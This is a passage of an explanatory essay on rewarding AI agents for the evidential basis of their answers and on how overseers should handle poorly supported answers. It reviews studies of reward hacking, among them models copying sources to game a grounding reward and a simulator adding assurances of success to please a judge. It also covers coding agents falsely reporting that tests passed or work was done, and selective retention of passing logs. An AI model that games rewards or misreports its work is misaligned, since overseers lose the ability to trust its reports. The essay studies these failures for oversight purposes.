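A large number of tasks also does not guarantee that shortcuts fail. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that a model that has seen three problems of one type may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may answer the next by completing a familiar pattern. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Rewarding accuracy generally made their written reasoning less faithful, even when the researchers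 added altered examples to the training data.

### Right answers and faulty steps in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison, in a language task, of supervising a model's final answers and supervising its reasoning steps. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on school mathematics problems. One version learned from its own attempts that reached the right final answer, and another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

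At test time, each version generated 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model that scores attempts. They trained one kind of reward model to predict whether an attempt would reach the right answer, and another on human judgments of whether the steps so far were correct. They also used the reward model's scores to train some versions further.

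People then checked the reasoning in 200 correctly answered problems for each version.

| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
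| Human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then scores from a step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human solutions, then scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two versions were about equally accurate, but by these figures, the one that learned from final answers reached the right answer through faulty steps on about 15% of all problems, compared with 9% for the version that imitated people. Checking only the final answers would catch none of these cases. In one, the model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still gave the correct answer, 12.

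The reasoning figures are rough. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

A reward model trained only on outcomes judged steps surprisingly like one trained on steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps seldom lead to the right answer. In other subjects, a model can score well by behaving badly, for instance by manipulating users into saying that they are satisfied.

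Sound reasoning may also make errors easier to predict. Skipping the 30% of problems on which the reward model had the lowest confidence cut the error rate about fivefold for models that had imitated human solutions and about threefold for the one that had learned from final answers. This supports the view that a good basis for an answer is a useful sign that it is correct, though Uesato and colleagues didn't establish that the reasoning caused the difference.

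In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI then repeated the comparison on harder problems with far more data. They had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of competition problems. On questions from recent exams, it succeeded 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

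The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed, using a large reward model instead of humans to supply them. Step labels again produced the better reward model. Step labels help because a wrong final answer doesn't show which step was wrong. With few step labels and many outcome labels, the two methods performed about equally well, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues had found similar accuracy for both.

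Lightman and colleagues used step labels to train reward models, but never used those reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their experiment shows that step labels produce a better judge of solutions, but it didn't test whether they produce a better reasoner. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that even a model that learned to write sound steps might not reach its answers through them.

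Later researchers have tried to replace the expensive human labels. *ParaStepVerifier*, the method in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), has language models check whether each step follows from the problem and the valid steps before it. *GRACE* (2026) rewards individual steps in reasoning about supplied text. Rewarding only the task score made a 1.7-billion-parameter model better at the task but lowered the faithfulness of its steps from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both and also helped models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

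### Paying for answers only above a threshold

Another response to lucky answers is to reward guessing less. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because of how people grade them. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

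They propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If the model's chance of being right is p and a wrong answer costs k points, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)k.

"I don't know" still scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if p/(1 − p) is greater than k. To make this true exactly when p exceeds a chosen threshold t, the grader sets

k = t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, apparently by mistake.) At 80% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% confidence, the expected score is −0.2, so it should not. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions so that the model can take the required confidence into account.

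This scoring rewards calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but it doesn't directly reward having good evidence. If tests pass on nineteen nights out of twenty, an agent that says yes from habit can be 95% sure and expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 points, so it should still answer even if it hasn't opened the log. The penalty does make reading more attractive. An agent that always reads a reliable log expects 1 point, and the penalty increases its lead over the habitual agent from 0.05 to 0.20 points. A threshold above 95% would make the habitual agent decline to answer, but an agent with a leaked grading file could be nearly certain and would pass almost any threshold.

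The same is true of rewards for stating one's confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that right-or-wrong rewards often worsen models' calibration. They had models state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier score, (q − c)², from the reward, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The habitual agent is right 95% of the time, so it can do this by always saying "95%".

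### Paying for support

Developers can instead make the reward depend on the evidence. *MedAgent-R1* describes a medical agent that searches guidelines and research, writes a list of claims with citations, and gives an answer. The researchers first trained it to imitate a stronger model's work, keeping only examples with right answers and well-supported claims. They then continued training it with different rewards.

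| Training | Right answers | Claims uncited or unsupported by their citations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then outcome reward | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then outcome and support rewards, added together | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Then outcome reward paid only if every claim has support, plus support reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |

The outcome reward undid much of what the agent had learned by imitation. An agent might correctly recommend a heart drug but claim that it cuts the risk of an event by 38%, when the cited trial found 14%. Khan and Bhuyan found that three outcome-trained search agents were not clearly worse than their base model, but they measured whether planted words changed a citation, not whether the citation supported the claim.

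In the last version, the main part of the reward is

(1 if the answer is right and every claim has support, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × F.

A checker scores how strongly each claim's own citations support it, from 0 to 1. F is the average of these scores if they all exceed 0.7, and −0.5 otherwise. A right answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.25. A wrong answer whose scores all exceed 0.7 and average 0.9 earns 0.45, and a right answer with the same support earns 1.45. Accuracy did not fall, even though a well-supported wrong answer earns more than a right answer with one unsupported claim.

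The improvement in support probably reflects more than learning to pass the checker, because a different model, GPT-5.5, judged the claims for the table's last column, and physicians largely agreed with its verdicts. The agent's advice also became safer. On a set of medical consultations, the outcome reward raised the accuracy score by 9.5 points over imitation but left safety almost unchanged. The version that required support scored 13.2 points higher on safety than the outcome-trained one.

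The paper acknowledges that its reward can require an agent to find evidence that supports its answer, but can't ensure that the agent used that evidence to reach it. An agent could still choose an answer first and justify it afterward. There is some sign that the agent trained with this reward relied more on what it found than the outcome-trained agent did, since replacing the evidence with irrelevant material reduced its accuracy more.

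Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, rewarded a search agent for reasoning that properly took account of what it had just retrieved. They started from the training method for Search-R1, an agent trained on outcomes, and gave the new reward a weight of only 0.05, against 1 for a right answer. Averaged over seven sets of questions, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and the share of reasoning steps judged to meet the new standard rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. However, the same reward model scored the steps during and after training, so some of the gain in reasoning may reflect a better fit to that model's scoring.

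The comparison also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to reasoning. Another version of Search-R1, with an added reward for correct formatting, was about as accurate at 43.6%, but only 36.3% of its steps passed. It often ran one search after another without discussing what it had found.

A reward can also cover the whole chain of evidence behind an answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) splits a complicated question into simple facts that a checker can verify. An agent earns credit for naming the people or things involved, citing sources that support each fact, and linking the facts to its answer. Agents trained with both this reward and an outcome reward consistently outperformed agents trained with an outcome reward alone.

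### Learning to please the checker

Zhou and colleagues improved accuracy only when they waited until the second pass through the training data to phase in the new reward. When they applied it from the start, 76.6% of steps passed the check, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They may be right, but an agent that had become more careful with its evidence, and lost some accuracy as a result, could produce the same two numbers. A judge that had no role in training would help distinguish between these explanations.

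In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report much clearer evidence of gaming. They rewarded models for the share of sentences in a long answer that the supplied passages supported. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model raised this share from 87.1% to 98.9%. But its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, the share of copied text rose from 39% to 73%, and the share of expected answers they contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

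Copying pays because the passages almost always support a sentence taken from them. If a fraction ρ of an answer's sentences are copies, the expected reward is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a),

where s_c is the share of copied sentences with support and s_a is the share for sentences the model wrote itself. In one set of answers that people had labeled, these were 98.1% and 87.8%. At those rates, going from 30% copied sentences to 70% raises the reward from about 0.91 to 0.95, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

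Penalties that discouraged one shortcut led the model to take others. When Pham and colleagues penalized the model for drifting too far from its original behavior, its copying stopped increasing, but it declined 14.7% of questions, up from 6.1%. When they penalized copying instead, it declined 64.5%, and most of its sentences added nothing to what the question already implied, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

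Some rewards seem to encourage copying. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, the judge's instructions describe a fully supported statement as one that is "almost identical" to its source. Another 40% of the citation reward depends on structure rather than content. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) guards against similar copying by comparing each new sentence of a model's reasoning with the text before it, presumably because a model can easily stay faithful to earlier text by repeating it. When the image researchers added faithfulness to their reward, training favored easy strategies, such as following captions that happened to be correct.

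Copying is not obviously a fault, though, when answers are judged by their evidential basis. A sentence that repeats a passage word for word very probably came from it, and this is harder to establish for a paraphrase. A witness who repeats exactly what someone told them also has better grounds for what they say than one who restates it as fact. The Qwen model's copied answers fell short because they told the reader too little.

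Pham and colleagues' solution rewards a sentence only if it is mostly in the model's own words, adds information beyond the question, and is supported by the passages. It also calculates a separate advantage for each sentence, so a copied sentence no longer gets credit for appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the typical error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. People who checked one model's answers without knowing which version wrote them found 24.8% of the sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%.

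This reward gives no credit for declining to answer, so the models also refused less often, including when the passages didn't contain the answer. In those cases the judge preferred the original model's refusal.

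## Should an overseer reject, mark down or send back answers with a poor basis?

An overseer should usually send back an answer with a poor basis and ask for the missing evidence, as long as preventing the likely errors is worth the effort of checking. Rejecting such answers discards many that are right. Marking them down helps mainly when the overseer is comparing or training agents. The basis hardly matters for some answers, such as a proof that a computer can verify.

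### The argument and its premises

The case for scoring the basis rests on four premises:

1. Overseers often can't check whether an answer is correct.
2. Answers with a good basis are more likely to be correct.
3. Overseers can measure the basis.
4. Scoring the basis won't corrupt the measurement.

The premise about correctness is the strongest, because everyday questions come without an answer key and users often discover an error only when something breaks. In one case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent told a user that its change would ensure the missing database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every instruction to create a table. On average, clearing up a false claim took 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the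 user's own. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect correctness to become harder to check. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, they argue that if agents come to know more than people about a subject, evaluators won't be able to judge the output and will have to judge whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent.

The evidence that a good basis predicts a correct answer is positive but mixed. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested missed more planted defects when they falsely claimed a complete review than when they had opened every file. But *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a 2023 result in which correctness and support from sources had a correlation of only 0.45, where 1 would be perfect. *SearchAtlas* (2026) examines 100 searches in which the quality of the search didn't match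 the correctness of the answer. One agent decided without evidence that a question was about the singer Bruno Mars, then searched methodically for facts about him and ignored those that didn't fit. Other agents searched badly and were right, sometimes because they already knew the answer. The paper selected only mismatches, so it doesn't show how common they are.

How well overseers can measure an answer's basis depends on which part they measure. They can judge fairly well whether a source supports a claim. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, automated verdicts on this matched human ones 93% of the time. Overseers can also check an agent's account of its actions against a good log. A detector built for this scored 93% on 419 real work reports, on a measure that gives equal weight to honest and false reports. The same model scored about 80% when researchers simply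 asked it to find false claims.

An agent's use of evidence is much harder to measure, because the overseer has to rerun the task with altered evidence, and the alteration can itself change how much the agent relies on the evidence. When Zhang and Li disguised the names of genes in ten tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. An agent may therefore rely on the data in a disguised test but on its memory when it recognizes the question.

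The premise about corruption is the weakest. When developers reward models for supporting their answers with sources, the models can learn to copy those sources. In another study, a simulator trained against a judge learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores without making it more accurate. The premise is more likely to hold if the overseer relies on records that the agent doesn't write and keeps the score out of training. Even then, developers may choose models and instructions that happen to score well.

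### Thirty-three answers without a lookup

Bronder's experiment cleanly tests whether an overseer can find and repair poorly based answers without knowing the right ones. Each task showed a model a table of five candidates and asked which one met the stated conditions. The model could name a candidate only if exactly one qualified, and otherwise had to answer "not established".

In one task, a candidate needed three YES entries to qualify. Lucas had all three, while Emma had two and her third was missing from the table. Under the instructions, a missing value was unknown, not false, and the model could use one lookup to find it. The model noted that a YES would make Emma a second qualifier, but didn't count her because it couldn't confirm the value. It named Lucas without using the lookup, an answer that would be correct only if Emma's missing entry was NO.

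Bronder's rule tests every value the missing entry could take and flags such an answer as unsupported without using the answer key or the model's reasoning.

Bronder gave 256 such tables to Qwen3-32B, twice each. The model used the lookup in 469 of its 512 responses, and the rule flagged 33 of the 512 (6.4%). The flagged answers came from 31 tables. On 29 of those tables the model made the mistake in only one of its two attempts, so an overseer couldn't have avoided the problem by learning which tables to distrust.

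A second model, Gemma 4, used the lookup all 512 times and never gave an unsupported answer. This may reflect good judgment about when to look, or a habit of always looking. Every table in that experiment had a value missing, so Bronder hasn't tested which. Bronder also ran Gemma with the sampling settings meant for Qwen, and Google's recommended settings might give different results.

Each of the 33 conversations was then restored to the moment after the unsupported answer and continued in three ways. Each continuation added a lookup result, and the results differed by a single character.

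| What the lookup result showed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| The named candidate was not the only one that qualified | Withdrew its answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| The named candidate was the only one that qualified | Kept its answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| No value | Kept its answer in 33 of 33 cases |

When given evidence, the model corrected every wrong answer and kept every right one. Another turn alone did not help. Bronder also varied which letter stood for which value from table to table, so the model can't have been reacting to a particular letter.

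The setting is very artificial because the table marks the gap and a single lookup, which is never wrong, fills it. Few overseers could list every value that a missing piece of evidence might take. An overseer who could do that and compute the right answer for each value could get the answer from one lookup, without the model. The experiment also tested only whether a model would withdraw a firm answer, not whether it would give one after wrongly declining. It shows that detection and repair are possible in principle, but not how often real agents need them.

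### What each rule would have done

The 64 cases from Bronder's earlier experiment allow a direct comparison of rules. Qwen gave 43 supported answers, all right, and 21 unsupported ones, of which 11 were right by luck.

| Rule for unsupported answers | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them | 54 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject them | 43 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
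| Send them back with the missing evidence | 64 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

Bronder tested the first and last of these rules, and the middle row follows from the same counts. Sending answers back is clearly best here unless a check takes a lot of time or money. Rejection removes ten errors, but it also removes eleven true answers, which the overseer can't tell apart from the errors without doing the check.

The choice in other settings depends on four quantities. Suppose a right answer is worth v, a wrong one costs c, a check costs k, and a poorly based answer has a chance p of being right. Having no answer is worth nothing. If the check always settles the question, the expected values are

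accept: pv − (1 − p)c
reject: 0
send back: v − k.

Sending back therefore beats accepting if k < (1 − p)(v + c), and beats rejecting if k < v.

In Bronder's cases p was about a half, mainly because of how the tables were built, but an agent that says from habit that last night's tests passed may be right 95% of the time. If a false "yes" does as much harm as a true one does good, opening the log is worthwhile only if it takes effort worth less than a tenth of the answer's value. If a false "yes" does twenty times as much harm, because the company would release broken software, the habitual answer is slightly worse than no answer, and the overseer should have the log read even if the effort is worth almost as much as an answer.

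Marking an answer down affects how agents are ranked but not which answer the user gets, so it has no place in this calculation. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) marks answers down in a benchmark of 405 investigations of natural disasters, where half of the score is for the answer and half for the documented research. It doesn't prescribe an order of steps, so an agent can begin with official reports or with weather records and still get full marks. An agent that gave a perfect answer with no documented support would get half marks, as would one that did the research properly but reached a wrong conclusion. Flynt's system can be harsher. It gave one plausible answer zero because the agent had never retrieved the document that the answer depended on.

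No general principle determines these weights. Someone choosing an agent to work unsupervised next year should give the research more weight than someone who only wants this year's answers, for the same reasons that applied to the reader and the guesser.

### Sending back real work

*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule of this kind on 500 real software problems. Before a coding agent starts, the paper's system, ECLoop, uses a language model to read the problem report and list what the agent should examine, such as the other parts of the program that call the function it may edit. Whenever the agent tries to edit the code or submit its work, a fixed program searches the agent's log for those steps. If the agent has skipped one, ECLoop holds the action and tells the agent what it hasn't examined.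 After three holds, ECLoop lets the action through and records the gap.

| Model and agent software | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex CLI | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex CLI | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 |

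The agents used 1.4–12.1% less text with ECLoop than without it, because they spent less time on fixes that were never going to work. This weakens the most obvious objection to checking evidence, that it creates extra work. The refusals seem to have mattered more than the running list of missing evidence: on a sample of 100 problems, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system, 63 without the list, and 58 without the refusals. But both models are well behind the current frontier, and a stronger agent may already check the evidence before it edits.

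Asking a model to think again is not a substitute. Xu and colleagues also had each model review and revise its finished work up to three times, and both solved slightly fewer problems than with no review. Interruptions can do more harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes one set of runs in which a critic model's interventions turned eleven right answers into wrong ones and corrected only seven wrong ones. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the agent immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo", but after three interventions it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling the question required.

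An overseer who sends an answer back should name the missing evidence or supply it, rather than express general doubt. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging a warning by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. It also recommends comparing actions over the same number of attempts, since a second try may succeed by chance.

Strict rules can also block good work. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, built a system that refuses to rule on a case if the file lacks a required type of document. On Salas's own complete files, it made no wrong refusals in 120 runs. On 30 files that separate AI agents had put together and reviewed, it caught all 23 incomplete files but blocked all seven complete ones. After a repair, it still let through only 3 of 20 complete files. The program applied its rule correctly each time, but the rule didn't fit files that someone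 else had written. An overseer should count false refusals on new material before letting such a rule reject answers automatically.

### Four kinds of answer

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether the model reasoned its way there, remembered the proof or found it in a file. The overseer still has to check that the formal statement matches the question. After that, asking where the proof came from would only add work, unless the overseer wants to know how the model will do on the next theorem.

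An agent's report of its own actions is at the other extreme, because the action itself is the evidence for the report. "I ran the tests" can't be true if the agent didn't run them. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, an agent reported "All tests pass" after twelve actions in which it had only read files and searched the test code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 real reports.

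The overseer should accept an agent's report of an action only if a log entry matches it, and otherwise send the agent back to do the work. In a small test by Salas, a model that reviewed its own plan declared the job complete in all three runs, although proof of one of the six required steps was missing. With a separate check on the proofs, the system asked for the missing proof and closed the job only once it had received it.

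For a factual summary, whether the cited sources support the claims matters more than whether the model used those sources to write it. A reader who can open the cited page and find the claim there loses little if the model remembered the fact and found the page afterwards. An overseer can also score support sentence by sentence. Rejecting a whole summary for one unsupported sentence would waste the rest, so it makes more sense to ask the model for a source and delete the sentence if it finds none.

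A record of sources is also useful when one of them changes. In another of Salas's tests, a new privacy rule affected one of six completed tasks. A system that had recorded which tasks depended on the old rule redid only that one. A system without such records redid all six, which was safe but unnecessary for the other five. This is a reason to record the basis even of answers known to be right. However, Salas wrote the test cases and told both systems about the change.

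The hardest case is a judgment whose basis nobody can trace, like that of Turri's butcher, who can tell the weight of meat by looking at it. A model that predicts which patients will get worse may draw on patterns from millions of training examples. If the overseer rejects every answer that lacks a traceable basis, patients lose the benefit of any patterns in the model that doctors have missed. Sending the prediction back for an explanation may produce only a plausible account that played no part in the prediction.

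The overseer should base acceptance of such a judgment on its record. They can compare past predictions with what happened, including for unusual patients, to estimate p. The redraft of Rule 707 would similarly let a party offer proof of a low error rate to make up for the lack of an explanation of a system. The overseer can also treat the prediction as a lead and order a test to confirm it. If there is no record and no test, and a mistake would be serious, the overseer can reasonably reject the prediction, even though this will sometimes discard a real insight.

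### Which of the courts' reasons survive

A court normally decides a case once, and nobody can repeat the event in question. An overseer can run an agent again, question it, change the log and grade thousands of its answers. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a method in which an agent gathers evidence, and a new call to the same model then answers the question from that evidence alone, without seeing the agent's reasoning. A court can't do this with a witness, who can't forget their conclusion and consider the evidence afresh. However, the new call can't recover anything that the agent failed to find.

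Rejection also has different consequences for a court and an overseer. When a judge excludes Ben's testimony, the trial continues with the other evidence, and the burden of proof decides the case if that evidence isn't enough. An overseer who rejects an agent's only answer may have no such default, and the manager still has to decide whether to release the software.

The lack of cross-examination is a poor reason to reject an AI's answer, because the overseer can change the evidence and ask again, which reveals more than most questions would. The audience may still be too trusting, since language models acting as judges can be swayed by a confident closing message. But hiding that message and showing the judge the log is better than discarding the answer.

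Nance's argument that refusing weak evidence makes people bring better evidence applies best to AI agents. Refusal works faster on an agent than on a lawyer because the agent can open the log within seconds. As in court, refusal fails when no better evidence exists, for example when someone has deleted last night's log.

Two other reasons apply to some answers, but not to answers about software tests. Enoch and colleagues argued that relying on statistics about a crowd weakens each person's reason to obey the law. Similarly, if a company's AI accused employees of fraud because fraud was common in their department, employees could have less reason to be honest, since honesty wouldn't protect them from accusation. People accused by a machine may also feel entitled to challenge the source of the accusation, even if it is accurate.

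An overseer also still has reason to distrust the party that offers the evidence. A developer reporting on the safety of its own model has a reason to leave out test runs that went badly, and an outsider may have no way to repeat the tests.

### An audit trail, and claims cut down to the record

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose that people should trust an AI as a source of knowledge only if it meets three conditions. It should demonstrate competence, including in judging how reliable evidence is. It should show intellectual virtues such as honesty about the limits of its knowledge. And its claims should be falsifiable, meaning that others can inspect and challenge them.

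To make its claims falsifiable, an agent would provide an audit trail on request. This would set out the evidence for a conclusion, the tools the agent used, how it chose its sources, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. Agents would also carry secure digital identities, and systems would keep signed records of who or what produced each piece of content.

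The framework is more a set of goals than a scoring rule, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Current models often produce explanations that don't reflect how they reached an answer. Users may ignore a long explanation, or trust an answer more just because it comes with one. Signed records show where content came from, not whether it is true, and governments or companies could use them to spy on people.

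The most useful item in the audit trail may be the conditions under which the conclusion would fail, because an overseer can test them. When an agent says it would answer no if the log showed a failure, the overseer can add a failure to a copy of the log and ask again, without having to trust the agent's account of its own reasoning.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, propose something narrower, for reports about AI experiments. A report may claim only what the surviving records support. They first ask whether the records are sufficient for a claim, which they define by comparing possible runs. Let E(r) be the record that run r leaves behind, and let c(r) be the truth about the claim in that run. The record is sufficient if, for any two runs,

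E(r₁) = E(r₂) ⇒ c(r₁) = c(r₂).

Suppose a log counts only the tests that passed. A run with 200 passes and no failures leaves the same record as a run with 200 passes and one failure, so even a skilled reader can't tell from the log whether every test passed.

They then ask whether the records cover every run. An agent could run an unreliable test suite five times and keep only the log of the one run that passed. That log would be authentic and sufficient for a claim about that run. To expose missing runs, the experimenters sign a list of all planned runs before starting, and each run must leave a final record.

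A program checks each claim against the records and returns "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive". Zhu and Chang applied it to 1,392 earlier records of simulated sales involving AI agents. One experiment seemed to show that a safeguard worked, but the program marked the comparison invalid because the two groups had made offers in different formats. A later experiment fixed this and found an average effect of +37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3. The program accepted a description of what happened in those sales, but not the claim that the safeguard had a stable effect.

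This suggests a response between accepting and rejecting an answer, which is to narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. An agent that hasn't opened last night's log but has the earlier ones could report that the suite passed on nineteen of the last twenty nights. The manager would learn something true and also see that nobody had checked last night's log.

Zhu and Chang then ran 30 new sales under a list signed in advance. When they withheld one final record, the program correctly returned "inconclusive" for coverage. The records added only 0.021% to the model's running time, so the extra time is not much of an objection to keeping them.

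Trust is a bigger problem, because one operator held all the keys in the experiment, and no such system can detect a sale that never reached the recorder or a customer profile that is false but consistent. The rules are also hard to follow. When Zhu and Chang gave another AI model the written rules and asked it to predict the program's verdicts on eleven faults, it got three right. The method works only for claims that a program can recompute from records, such as the number of tests that passed, so it cannot assess the expert judgments whose basis is hardest to check.
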